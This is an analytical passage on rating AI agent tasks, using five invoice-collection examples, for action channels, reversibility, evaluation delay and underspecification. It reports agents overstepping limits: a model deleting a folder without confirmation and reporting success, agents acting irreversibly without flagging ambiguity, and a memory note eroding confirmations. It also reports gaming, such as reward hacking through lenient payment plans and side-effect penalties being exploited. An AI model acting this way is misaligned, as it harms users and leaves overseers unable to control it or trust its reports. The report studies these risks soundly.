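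Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put empowerment on a scale from 0 to 1, with constrained agents below 0.33 and comprehensive agents at 0.67 or above. They don't explain how to convert bits to that scale. One way is to divide an agent's bits by the most control anyone could have in its environment. The colour agent then gets 2 out of 2 and the database agent 1 out of 1, so both score 1 and count as comprehensive. Dividing both by the same number, such as 10 bits, gives 0.2 and 0.1, so the colour agent again scores higher.

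Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest empowerment only for the rows of the matrix and rely on the columns to show how consequential the environment is. But the screen and the database are both digital, and any column a rater chooses for one could also hold the other. Weighting each result by its importance would fix the ranking, but the rater would first have to judge the consequences, which is most of the work the measurement was supposed to save.

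Empowerment also leaves out effects the agent can't observe. Klyubin and colleagues designed it this way because they wanted a quantity an organism could use to guide its own behaviour. If the system in Task C can't see customers' replies or payments, its influence on them adds nothing to its empowerment, even if a badly worded message loses the firm its best customer. The calculation also covers only a chosen number of steps, so a reply that arrives after the last step doesn't count.

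Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, nevertheless estimate a version of the measure from transcripts of language-model agents at work. Their version averages over what the agent actually does instead of taking the maximum. The method converts each observation and action into a list of numbers, so that two descriptions of the same situation get similar numbers. It then trains a network to predict which later observations belong with which actions, and compares the network's predictions with and without the action as input.

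The first tests of the method used small text games in which the true empowerment could be calculated. In one game, an agent trapped between immovable boxes had very low empowerment, an agent with an open route had more, and an agent that could push the boxes aside had the most. The estimates followed the true values closely, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. In the games and in more realistic web and tool-use tests, agents with higher empowerment tended to do better at their tasks.

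Song and colleagues propose empowerment as a stand-in for general capability, which is different from coupling. The mathematical link they draw on assumes that rewards are spread evenly across the states an agent might reach. That assumption is reasonable when nobody knows which goals the agent will have, but poor for a firm that cares far more about whether its database exists than about the colour of a screen. For coupling, the measure is most useful at zero, the value for a system that cannot change anything. Above zero, more bits of empowerment need not mean more coupling.

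### Effects that run through people

The last step, asking whether a person stands between an action and its effect, is harder than it seems. Chan and colleagues count only effects "without mediation or intervention by a human" as direct, so advice has no direct impact, however often people follow it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel disagree in practice, because they give ChatGPT-3.5 an E.2 for its influence on what people think and decide.

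People can follow machines when they shouldn't. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which people in an emergency followed a robot into further danger, apparently because they trusted its designers to have made it competent. The same paper also describes predictive systems that, depending on how developers train them, can shift users' interests instead of getting better at predicting them. When that happens, the system is changing its users, and they aren't checking its output.

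A rater therefore has to distinguish a person who checks an action from a person who is subject to it. For the score, a person stands between an action and its effect only if they see the action beforehand and have the authority to refuse it. The customer in Task C, who reads the reminder and decides whether to pay, doesn't meet this test because they can't stop a threatening or mistaken reminder from arriving. The reminder's arrival is already an effect, and the payment is a further one. A literal reading of the mediated environment would make the customer an intermediary, because no money moves until they act. But if recipients counted as intermediaries, a system that phoned people and frightened them into paying debts they didn't owe would appear to have only indirect effects.

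Advice that people always follow is the hardest case to score. Suppose the clerk in Task A has sent 500 drafts in a row without changing a word. For customers, the result is much the same as in Task C, but that alone doesn't justify a higher score, because the drafts may have been good. The firm could test whether the clerk is really checking by slipping in a few drafts with the wrong amount. If they go out, the firm should score Task A as though the system sent the messages itself until it has fixed the check. This evidence isn't available before the task starts, so the initial score has to follow the design.

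### Scores for the five tasks

On the illustrative scale, a task scores 0 if the system has no tool that can act on anything beyond its own output, and 1 if it has such a tool but a person approves each action. It scores 2 if actions take effect without individual approval through one narrow channel, and 3 if they do so through several channels or a general-purpose one.

| Task | Action channels | Person in between | Score |
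|---|---|---|---|
| A: draft a reminder | None | Reads and sends the draft | 0 |
| B: send to a fixed list | Email | Approves each message | 1 |
| C: choose customers and send | Email | Nobody | 2 |
| D: cut overdue invoices by 30% | Email, telephone, payment plans, referral to collectors | Nobody | 3 |
| E: delete old records | Live database | Confirms once for the whole job | 2 |

The system in Task A can read the ledger but produces only a draft. Tasks B and C use the same email account and differ only in the clerk's approval. If the firm gave the system in Task C a web browser with the staff's logins, the score would rise to 3 even if the instructions stayed the same.

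Task D's channels are all fairly narrow, but it scores 3 because it has several and they reach further than a reminder does. A payment plan changes when a customer has to pay, and a referral brings in a debt collector whose behaviour the firm doesn't control.

Task E's score is the most debatable, since a person confirms the deletion. It scores above 1 because one click covers every record that matches the rule, and the person may never see those records. It gets the same score as Task C because each acts through one narrow channel without approval of individual actions, even though a deleted record and an unwanted email are very different losses. If the system showed a clerk each record and waited for a decision, Task E would drop to 1.

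## Scoring whether mistakes can be undone

Raters who call a mistake "reversible" tend to treat three questions as one. Can anyone restore the earlier state? How much money or effort would that take, and who would have to cooperate? How much harm would the mistake do in the meantime? A firm that pays the wrong supplier may recover every dollar, but only if the supplier agrees, and by then the firm may have missed payroll.

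Tomašev and colleagues give three examples of irreversible tasks: executing a financial trade, deleting a database and sending an email outside the firm. Losing a database could close a business, while most emails do no harm, so the label "irreversible" can't measure how bad the result is.

A firm can score severity and reversibility separately and still merge them later, as Dayos did in IMDA's case study. It sorted its IT requests into three tiers, ranging from low in severity and fully reversible to high in severity and hard to reverse. A low-severity request that nobody can undo fits none of these tiers.

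### What restoring the earlier state takes

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state. Whoever is responsible for the action must already have the authority to write that state back without anyone else's help. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log may supply the record without giving anyone the authority to use it. An email to a customer fails the third condition because the customer has read it, and Task E fails the first because the firm has no copy of the records.

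Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes, from R0 to R4. An R0 call has no outside effect, and an R1 call meets all three conditions. After an R2 call, a known step of limited cost leads to a state that the responsible party accepts as equivalent. Recovery from an R3 call needs another person, an outside process or open-ended effort. R4 covers disclosure, permanent destruction and anything else that nobody can recall or compensate for.

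You often can't tell a tool's reversibility class from its name. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved text and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored text from a rich-text editor.

Restoring the earlier state can also cause new damage. In another test, an agent edited a file and someone else then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the later change in all four test files. A procedure that merged the versions removed only the agent's edit, but it left the file unchanged when both edits fell on the same line. These are small tests of particular claims, so they show how recovery can fail but don't measure how often.

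### Timing and scale

*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) assigns a cost to undoing an action. In its example, a shopping agent places an order, and undoing the order means getting back to a cart with the item in it. Each step has a cost of 1, except returning a delivered item, which has a cost of 10. Before the order ships, the agent can cancel it, search again and add the item to the cart, for a total cost of 3. Once the order ships, the total rises to 12.

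Those totals assume that everything goes well. The item may sell out before the agent can add it again, which forces another search. This can happen any number of times, so the worst-case total has no upper limit. Canonaco and colleagues therefore keep the worst case separate from the lowest possible total for recovery. They suggest that an agent ask a person before acting if it has no acceptable limit on the worst case.

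Whether a mistake can be undone depends as much on scale as on timing. Suppose a system lists an $80 product at $8. Until someone orders it, correcting the price fixes the mistake completely. After ten thousand orders, the firm can still correct the price, but it must also either give up $720,000 or cancel the orders and deal with the customers. IMDA makes a similar point about changes that create obligations, such as a contract or a sale.

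*Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early step in a long task can also limit later repairs. This is a problem for *Revisable by Design* (2026), which gives each task a "reversibility ratio" between 0 and 1 that depends on the task's tools and is known before work begins. The pricing tool is the same before and after the ten thousand orders, so the ratio is too, even though the orders make a mistake harder to undo. A rater should therefore assume that a mistake goes unnoticed for as long as it plausibly could, and score how hard it would be to recover at that point.

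### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a formal measure of what an action puts out of reach. They wanted to train agents to avoid needless damage, such as breaking a vase while carrying a box across a room. Their method subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward, so it needs a number for the damage. Relative reachability is the average, over all possible states of the world, of how much harder each state has become to reach:

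d = (1/n) × Σ max(R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0)

Here n is the number of possible states, c is the current state and b is the baseline state it is compared with. The sum runs over every state s. R(x; s) measures how easily an agent acting optimally can get from x to s, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, it is the probability of ever reaching s. Taking the maximum with zero prevents states that have become easier to reach from offsetting states that have become harder to reach.

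For example, a firm's records are either present or deleted, and its server is either on or off, which makes four states. Staff can switch the server on and off and can delete the records, but there is no backup. The baseline is the state before the deletion, with the records present and the server on.

| State | R from the baseline | R after deletion | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records present, server on | 1 | 0 | 1 |
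| Records present, server off | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Records deleted, server on | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Records deleted, server off | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The losses add up to 2, so d = 2/4 = 0.5. If staff could restore the records from a backup, all four states would stay reachable and d would be 0.

A second version of the measure also counts time by multiplying R by a fixed fraction for every step. With a fraction of 0.9 and a backup that takes one step to restore, R falls from 1 to 0.9 for the first state in the table and from 0.9 to 0.81 for the second. The losses add up to 0.19, and d is about 0.05. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that this version counts the time recovery takes but ignores its other downsides.

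Older measures depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, so breaking one vase scored as badly as breaking a hundred. Relative reachability scores the hundred as worse, but it is a poor guide to the amount of damage. In a database of 1,000 records, each either present or deleted, permanently losing one record makes half of all possible combinations unreachable, so d = 0.5. Losing all 1,000 raises d only to just under 1.

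### Choosing the baseline

Using the agent's starting state as the baseline, which is the obvious choice, penalizes the agent for changes that other people make. Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid game in which a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. Agents trained on relative reachability with this baseline took the sushi off the belt before the person could eat it, because eating it is irreversible.

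Another baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. In a second game, a vase breaks if it reaches the end of a belt, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so saving it counts as a departure from the baseline. Some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

Krakovna and colleagues prefer to compare the current state with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. They also project both states forward to catch delayed effects. This avoided both problems in their games, but doing nothing isn't always a sensible comparison. If a driver does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes and any coffee in it spills anyway, so an agent at the wheel would get no penalty for spilling the coffee.

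The baseline affects Task E too. If a clerk would have deleted the same records by hand this week, the task causes no additional permanent loss compared with leaving the system off. But compared with today's database, it destroys every record that matches the rule.

### Why the measure is hard to use, and what followed

The exact calculation requires the reachability of every state from every other state and a simulator to compute the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues say this is impractical for anything more complex than a grid game. The database of 1,000 records already has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, a number with 302 digits, and nobody could list all the possible states of a customer's opinion of the firm.

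Turner and colleagues later replaced states with goals in a method called attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applied the method to large worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. A single randomly generated goal was enough to help the agent avoid many side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) instead rewards an agent for preserving its ability to do other tasks later. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on Turner's method but adjusts the penalty's strength as the system runs, which gives formal guarantees about how often violations occur.

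*POLAR* (2026) is closer to what a firm needs. Before an agent calls a tool, the method searches for a sequence of steps that would reverse the call, and it blocks the call if the chances of reversing it are too low. Finding one such sequence is much easier than measuring every state. But reversing the call within the software doesn't help if an outsider has already acted on the mistake.

### Estimating severity from occupations

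Relative reachability treats all lost states as equally important. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, perhaps using human feedback, but leave this to later work. A firm can ask its staff how serious a mistake would be, but a researcher rating 177,000 tools needs a quicker method.

*How are AI agents used?* rates each tool's stakes by the occupation it supports. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched tools to work tasks in O\*NET, a US government database that lists tasks by occupation. In an O\*NET survey, workers report how their decisions usually affect other people or their employer's reputation, image or finances. Stein counts occupations that score below 50 out of 100 as low-stakes, those from 50 to 75 as medium-stakes and those above 75 as high-stakes. Most action tools supported medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration, though high-stakes financial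 occupations had more action tools than the overall pattern predicted.

Scoring a tool by the stakes of a whole occupation hides the differences between tools. Stein found that tools for high-stakes occupations usually help with the less consequential parts of the work. Medical tools, for instance, process images but don't authorise prescriptions. In Task D, a tool that looks up a balance and a tool that refers a debt to a collector could both get the score for bill collectors. The method can also underrate a tool, such as one that unlocks the building for a receptionist. Stein calls the exact scores imprecise and suggests that future work grade the reversibility and consequences of actions separately.

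Another question in the same survey may suit the purpose better. It asks how serious a worker's mistake would usually be if it were "not easily correctable", according to Singulariki's *Consequence of Error*, a web page that republishes the data. Because the question assumes the mistake is hard to correct, the answers should reflect severity alone. There is still only one figure for each occupation.

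### Whether people and agents take more care

A high score would matter less if people and agents were reliably careful before irreversible steps. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students do five everyday jobs using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use files and email. After each job, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting. When the agent emailed a professor without showing the message first, trust averaged 3.10 and the desire for approval averaged 4.65. When it checked which version of an assignment to submit, a job with higher stakes, the averages were 3.80 and 2.40.

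The students could check the assignment themselves before handing it in, but they couldn't unsend the email. Pochampally and colleagues caution that the jobs also differed in other ways, including whether anyone else saw the result, so reversibility may not explain the whole gap. The ratings also reflect what students wanted after the email had been sent. One student had told the agent to send it but still thought the agent should have waited for a review.

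Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested how cautious agents themselves are. In one task, a user asks an agent to cancel a reservation under a certain name, and the search shows one reservation but reports that two match. For 13 agents built on earlier models, the researchers compared irreversible actions with reversible versions. Some agents that had held back went ahead more often when they could undo the action, four of them by 21 to 44 percentage points in one variant.

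Acting on a guess is reasonable if the user finds out in time to reverse the action. But 11 of the 12 agents that acted after seeing the count of matching records mentioned the other match in at most half of those runs. The newest models that Zhao and colleagues tested, from Anthropic and OpenAI, never took the irreversible action when the search counted or listed both records, but took it in 93% to 100% of runs when the search gave no sign of a second record.

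Agents in other tests were less cautious. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash permanently deleted everything in a documents folder without asking for confirmation and reported success. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes how a saved note can make an agent less cautious. A user tells the agent not to ask before deleting one harmless file, and the agent records that this user prefers action to confirmation, "even for irreversible actions". It then applies the note to riskier jobs. In one such job, the agent did nothing unsafe in ten runs without the note. IMDA advises firms to enforce approvals through the system's controls where possible, because an agent may forget or bypass an instruction in its prompt.

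### Scores for the five tasks

On the illustrative scale, a task scores 0 if its mistakes leave nothing outside the system to undo. It scores 1 if the firm can fix ordinary mistakes cheaply and on its own, even if some trace remains. It scores 2 if recovery is expensive or needs other people's agreement, and 3 if nobody can restore what was lost. The table describes the harm done before a mistake is fixed, but the score doesn't count it.

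| Task | Restoring the earlier state | Cost and cooperation | Harm in the meantime | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: draft a reminder | Discard the draft | Seconds of a clerk's time | None | 0 |
| B: send to a fixed list | Impossible, but a correction can follow | Another email | Annoyance, or a customer who pays twice | 1 |
| C: choose customers and send | Impossible, but corrections can follow | A batch of emails | The same, for more customers | 1 |
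| D: cut overdue invoices by 30% | Partly possible | Customers and collectors must agree | Lost income, distressed customers | 2 |
| E: delete old records | Impossible without a backup | No remedy at any price | Perhaps none until someone needs a record | 3 |

The scores for Tasks B and C are the most open to dispute. Tomašev and colleagues count a sent email as irreversible, and Waghmare and Sufi would put it in R4. The score of 1 is based on what remains after a correction, which for a wrong amount or date is usually just the customer's memory of the mistake. This involves some judgement about what matters, which the firm makes on the customer's behalf. If the system sent one customer's account details to another, no correction would help and the right score would be 3.

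In Task D, the firm can recall a debt from a collector, but it can't undo the calls the collector has already made. It also can't withdraw a payment plan that a customer has accepted without the customer's agreement.

Task E gets the highest score even though the firm may never miss the records, while a wrongful referral in Task D could do serious harm and still score 2. If the firm had tested a backup and could restore it without outside help, Task E would score 1, provided that restoring the old records didn't overwrite newer ones.

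## Scoring how long it takes to learn whether the task went well

How much harm a mistake does depends partly on how soon the firm notices it. Evaluation delay measures how long that takes. It is easy to confuse with how long the system runs or how long a person would need for the same work. The delay has two parts, the time until the intended result is visible and the time until any side effects are.

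In Task C, the system might take ten minutes to choose the day's customers and write to them, which would have taken a clerk three hours. Customers who respond to a reminder might pay within two weeks, while a customer who took offence might stay until the end of the year and then buy elsewhere. Evaluation delay includes only these waits for customers to react, because the ten minutes and the three hours measure how much labour the firm saves.

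### How long the system runs

Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, its programming agent, from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It has fallen somewhat since mid-January, perhaps because many new users joined, or because people went back from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

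Turn duration rose smoothly across model releases, so Anthropic thinks users' growing trust and ambition probably contributed. But it also calls turn duration an imperfect proxy for autonomy. Faster models and sub-agents working in parallel shorten turns, while harder requests lengthen them.

The length of a turn doesn't predict how long it takes to learn whether the task went well. A programmer can often test the result of a 45-minute turn in seconds, but it may take six months to learn whether a payment offer the system wrote in 20 seconds was wise.

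### How long a person would need

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it estimates the time instead. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The human time at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon.

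An agent's chance of success varies between tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. In METR's example, an agent built on GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating a task doesn't make it longer. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so Task B is a task of a few minutes however many customers are on the list.

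Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), citing a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. He adds that the length of the tasks models can finish has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

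Individual horizon estimates are imprecise, especially long ones. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. One reason is that few long tasks have reliable data on how long they take humans. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. In May it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. The November update added much longer tasks.

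Two outside analyses suggest which parts of the result to trust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks barely get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A tenfold increase in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

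A horizon of a week and a longest turn of about 45 minutes measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that users stop their agents far too early. Anthropic made a similar comparison for Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was nearly five hours, and warned that the two figures are not directly comparable. METR's figure is the time a person would take, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. Anthropic's figure is elapsed time, and a turn ends whenever Claude asks a question, so one long job can take many turns. METR's agents also work without human interruptions or real consequences. Anthropic still concludes that users allow models less independence than the models can handle, which may be right, but the difference between the two figures doesn't measure how much less.

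For a firm considering Task D, the more serious problem is the kind of task METR uses. Its standard tasks have clear success criteria that software can check, so their evaluation delay is close to zero. They are also self-contained, whereas most human work that lasts for months involves collaboration, as METR (2026) notes. An agent could have a horizon of a week and still be poor at deciding which customers deserve more time to pay.

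There is some reason to expect such a gap. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and this is harder when success is vague or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where results are easy to check automatically, but cautioned that progress on other work may not have sped up in the same way.

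METR's November update also tested judgement by having models design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. But the staff could score each design as soon as they had read it, so the test measured how well models handle vague success criteria rather than slow results. Few tests have measured how well agents manage when results take months to arrive.

### The nearest published dimensions

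Long-term planning, which is on the list by Chan and colleagues, can vary independently of delay. A chess program plans many moves ahead, yet everyone knows the result when the game ends. The system in Task C could choose customers by a simple rule, without planning, and the firm would still have to wait to see who paid.

Planning and delay do make each other worse. Suppose the system in Task D offers generous terms in the second week and bases its later offers on the assumption that those terms worked. If they didn't, the firm finds out only after a series of decisions has gone wrong, and it may struggle to tell which decision was the first mistake.

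Duration, which Tomašev and colleagues include in their list, can also differ from delay, because a long job may produce results along the way. Sorting ten thousand old invoices might take a system a week, but a clerk could check the first hundred after an hour and stop the job if they were sorted wrongly.

Verifiability is closer to delay. Tomašev and colleagues give mathematical proofs and open-ended research as examples of work that is easy and hard to verify, respectively. Anthropic says that people can run a program to see whether it works, but that checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort.

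A firm can often solve a verification problem with money. If it can't judge a contract, it can pay a lawyer to read it this afternoon. But an expert can only forecast whether a customer will keep up a payment plan until March, and the firm has to wait to find out whether the forecast was right.

### What a long delay costs

First, slow feedback lets mistakes repeat before anyone can correct them. If Task C sends 20 reminders each working day and customers take two weeks to respond, the firm will have sent 200 before it learns much about the first batch. A badly chosen tone or a poor rule for picking customers would affect all 200.

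A longer wait also gives outside causes more time to affect the result. Overdue invoices may fall because the economy improved, because a large customer paid or because the firm stopped selling to its worst debtors. They may rise after a bad Christmas even if the system performed very well. The firm sees only one figure, and by the end of the quarter it may be unable to separate these causes.

Managers don't like waiting, so they tend to judge by early signs. In Task D, that might be the number of customers who promise to pay. This count can be useful, and the firm can check old ledgers to see how often such promises led to payment. But the count can become misleading if the system works to raise it, because the system might then accept any promise, however implausible.

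Even the official target in Task D is only an early sign of whether the firm will receive its money. Once a customer accepts a payment plan, the ledger may no longer list the invoice as overdue. The system could reach its 30% target by offering everyone twelve months to pay, and the missed instalments would appear only after the quarter had closed. Tomašev and colleagues call this general problem reward hacking or specification gaming, in which a system exploits loopholes in its measure of success. The longer the delay, the more damage this can do before anyone notices.

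### How long Task D needs

Suppose 20% of the firm's invoices normally become overdue. A 30% cut would bring this down to 14%. To find out whether the system caused the drop, the firm could randomly assign half its customers to the system, leave the rest with its staff, and compare the two groups. Both groups would go through the same economic conditions and Christmas season.

The firm also has to allow for luck, since some groups of customers pay better than others for no particular reason. The usual formula for the number of invoices needed in each group is:

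n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two overdue rates, 0.20 and 0.14. The value of a sets how often the firm would see a difference when none exists. For the conventional 5%, a is 1.96. The value of b sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a difference that does exist. For 80% power, b is 0.84. The sum becomes:

n = 7.84 × (0.1600 + 0.1204) / 0.0036 ≈ 611

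The firm's target was for this quarter, but it needs about 611 invoices in each group, or 1,222 altogether. If it issues 200 a quarter, that will take just over six quarters, and it must then wait for the last invoices to fall due.

Stopping after one quarter would leave only 100 invoices in each group. Even if the system cut the rate from 20% to 14%, the test would detect the drop only about one time in five. The result would most likely be inconclusive, and a manager could easily misread it as proof that the system doesn't work.

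The firm could get an answer faster by giving the system every customer and comparing the results with old invoices. It would then collect 611 new invoices in about three quarters, provided it had at least as many comparable old ones. But the two sets of invoices would come from different periods, so outside causes could explain a difference between them. A bigger effect would shorten the wait without giving up randomisation. If the system halved the overdue rate to 10%, the formula would give about 196 invoices per group, and the randomised test would take roughly two quarters.

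The six-quarter figure is optimistic because the formula treats every invoice as independent. A customer who pays one invoice late will often pay the next one late too. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of invoices per customer and r is how strongly one customer's invoices resemble each other, from 0 to 1. With four invoices per customer and an r of 0.3, the sample must be 1.9 times as large, and the test takes nearly three years.

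Side effects can be even harder to detect. Suppose the firm normally loses 5% of its customers a year and the system's calls raise this to 8%. By the same formula, detecting this increase would take about 1,056 customers in each group, more than a firm issuing 200 invoices a quarter is likely to have. The firm might hear complaints from individual customers, but it could not measure the overall loss this way.

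### Scores for the five tasks

On the illustrative scale, a task scores 0 if the firm can tell on the same day whether the intended result came about. It scores 1 if this takes up to a month, 2 if up to a quarter and 3 if longer. The table also records when side effects might appear, but this timing doesn't affect the score. The reversibility score already assumes that a mistake goes unnoticed for as long as it plausibly could, so including that delay here would count it twice. It is also easier for raters to put a date on a result named in advance than on an open-ended list of things that might go wrong.

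| Task | Intended result visible | Side effects visible | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: draft a reminder | When the clerk reads the draft | None from the draft itself | 0 |
| B: send to a fixed list | When the approved messages go out | Days or weeks later, if a customer objects | 0 |
| C: choose customers and send | Within about two weeks, as customers respond | Months later, if a customer leaves | 1 |
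| D: cut overdue invoices by 30% | After more than six quarters | Months or years later, if ever | 3 |
| E: delete old records | Immediately, by searching for records that match the rule | Possibly years later | 0 |

Tasks B and C involve similar messages but get different scores because the system makes different decisions. In Task B, the firm has already chosen the customers, and the clerk can judge each message by reading it. In Task C, the system also decides whom to contact, and the firm can't tell whether the system chose well until customers have had time to respond.

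Task D scores 3 because the system was told to cut the overdue figure, and finding out whether it caused a fall takes much longer than a quarter. The task would score 2 if the firm only wanted to know whether the figure had fallen, because the ledger will show that at the end of the quarter. While the firm waits to learn the cause, a manager could read a sample of the system's payment offers each week and ask whether the firm's own staff would have made them. This would catch an absurd offer within days, though it wouldn't show whether the reasonable-looking ones were bringing in more money.

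The 0 for Task E is the easiest score to misread. A search can confirm at once that the system followed the rule, but not whether the rule was right. A rater who counted side effects would give the task a 3, since the firm may not notice a missing record for years.

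## Scoring how much the instructions leave open

Task E's rule specifies which records the system deletes, while Task D's instruction sets a target and leaves the system to work out how to reach it. Chan and colleagues call this underspecification, the degree to which a system can achieve a goal set by its operators or designers without being told how.

### Two uses of one word

Chan and colleagues cite *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), which uses the word for a problem in training. Developers usually test a model on examples from the same source as its training data that they kept out of training. The paper calls a training process underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on that test. D'Amour and colleagues trained models for medical imaging, language processing and other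 uses, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which can affect a model's starting values. The models did about equally well on the ordinary test, but their results differed on tests of situations that matter in practice.

In both uses, many different solutions can meet the stated conditions equally well. The equation x + y = 10, for example, has infinitely many solutions. Similarly, daily phone calls and generous payment plans might each cut overdue invoices by 30%, though customers would have very different experiences.

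The two cases are otherwise mostly different. Training returns one of the equally good models more or less arbitrarily, and the developers may not know how the others would have behaved. A manager, though, may leave the method open on purpose, to save time or because the system can look up details the manager doesn't remember. The system can also ask when it is unsure. A precise instruction doesn't repair a gap in training either, since two models with the same test scores could both receive Task E's rule and still treat an oddly formatted date differently.

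### Means and ends

Chan and colleagues focus on tasks that someone specifies without saying how to do them. A request can also leave the goal open. "Delete by this rule" leaves neither the method nor the goal open. "Draft a polite letter" leaves the wording open. "Cut overdue invoices by 30%" leaves open the methods and also which side effects the firm will accept. The manager presumably wants customers to stay but hasn't said so, so the instruction covers only part of the goal.

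When instructions leave the means open, a system can often work them out by itself, for example by reading the ledger to find out which customers answer emails. But no ledger records how many customers the firm would be willing to lose for a 30% cut, and only someone at the firm can decide that.

Tomašev and colleagues cover this openness in separate entries for constraints, granularity and subjectivity. A rater could score all three, but in practice the firm needs to know how much the whole request leaves the system to decide.

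### Why goal complexity measures something else

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale for goal complexity grades what an agent can do, not how much a request leaves open.

| Level | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| GC.0 | Pursues no goal, so it isn't an agent |
| GC.1 | Pursue a single goal fairly directly |
| GC.2 | Pursue a single goal through a more complex sequence of actions |
| GC.3 | Break a complex goal into subgoals and pursue them fairly directly |
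| GC.4 | Balance and order many subgoals, some of them hard |
| GC.5 | Do all of this, generate its own goals without limit and interpret underspecified objectives |

An agent's level doesn't show how open its task is. A GC.4 agent can carry out Task E, but the rule leaves it nothing to decide. A firm could also give Task D to a GC.1 program that can only send one kind of email. The program would handle the request badly, but the request would be just as open. Chan and colleagues' definition has partly the same problem, because it refers to what the system "can accomplish". Placing underspecified objectives at GC.5 is also odd, since an ordinary chatbot can already turn a one-line request into a letter.

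Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest several ways to measure goal complexity, including the number of steps in the plan. But Task E might involve deleting 10,000 records one at a time without a single choice, while "settle this dispute for whatever seems fair" might take one email.

Another possible measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest possible description of a goal and the conditions for achieving it. "Cut overdue invoices by 30%" is five words long and very open. Adding "without using a debt collector or giving anyone more than three months to pay" makes the description longer and rules out many plans. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat a goal with constraints as more complex, which is reasonable for grading ability, because the constraints make the goal harder to reach. But the constraints also leave less open, so the score rises as openness falls. A rater could instead measure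 how much the instruction omits from a full description of what the firm wants, but someone would have to write that description first, and could then give it to the system.

They also mention Shannon entropy, which measures how unpredictable the final state is. Entropy comes closer, but like empowerment, it ignores how much each difference matters. A thousand equally likely wordings of a polite letter have about 10 bits of entropy, while three equally likely ways to collect a debt have about 1.6.

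### Experiments with incomplete instructions

People leave things out of instructions even when they try to include everything. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites a study that hired people to pass on complete instructions through a chat window, and they included everything only 34% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues point out that experienced people can also leave gaps by overestimating what a junior colleague knows.

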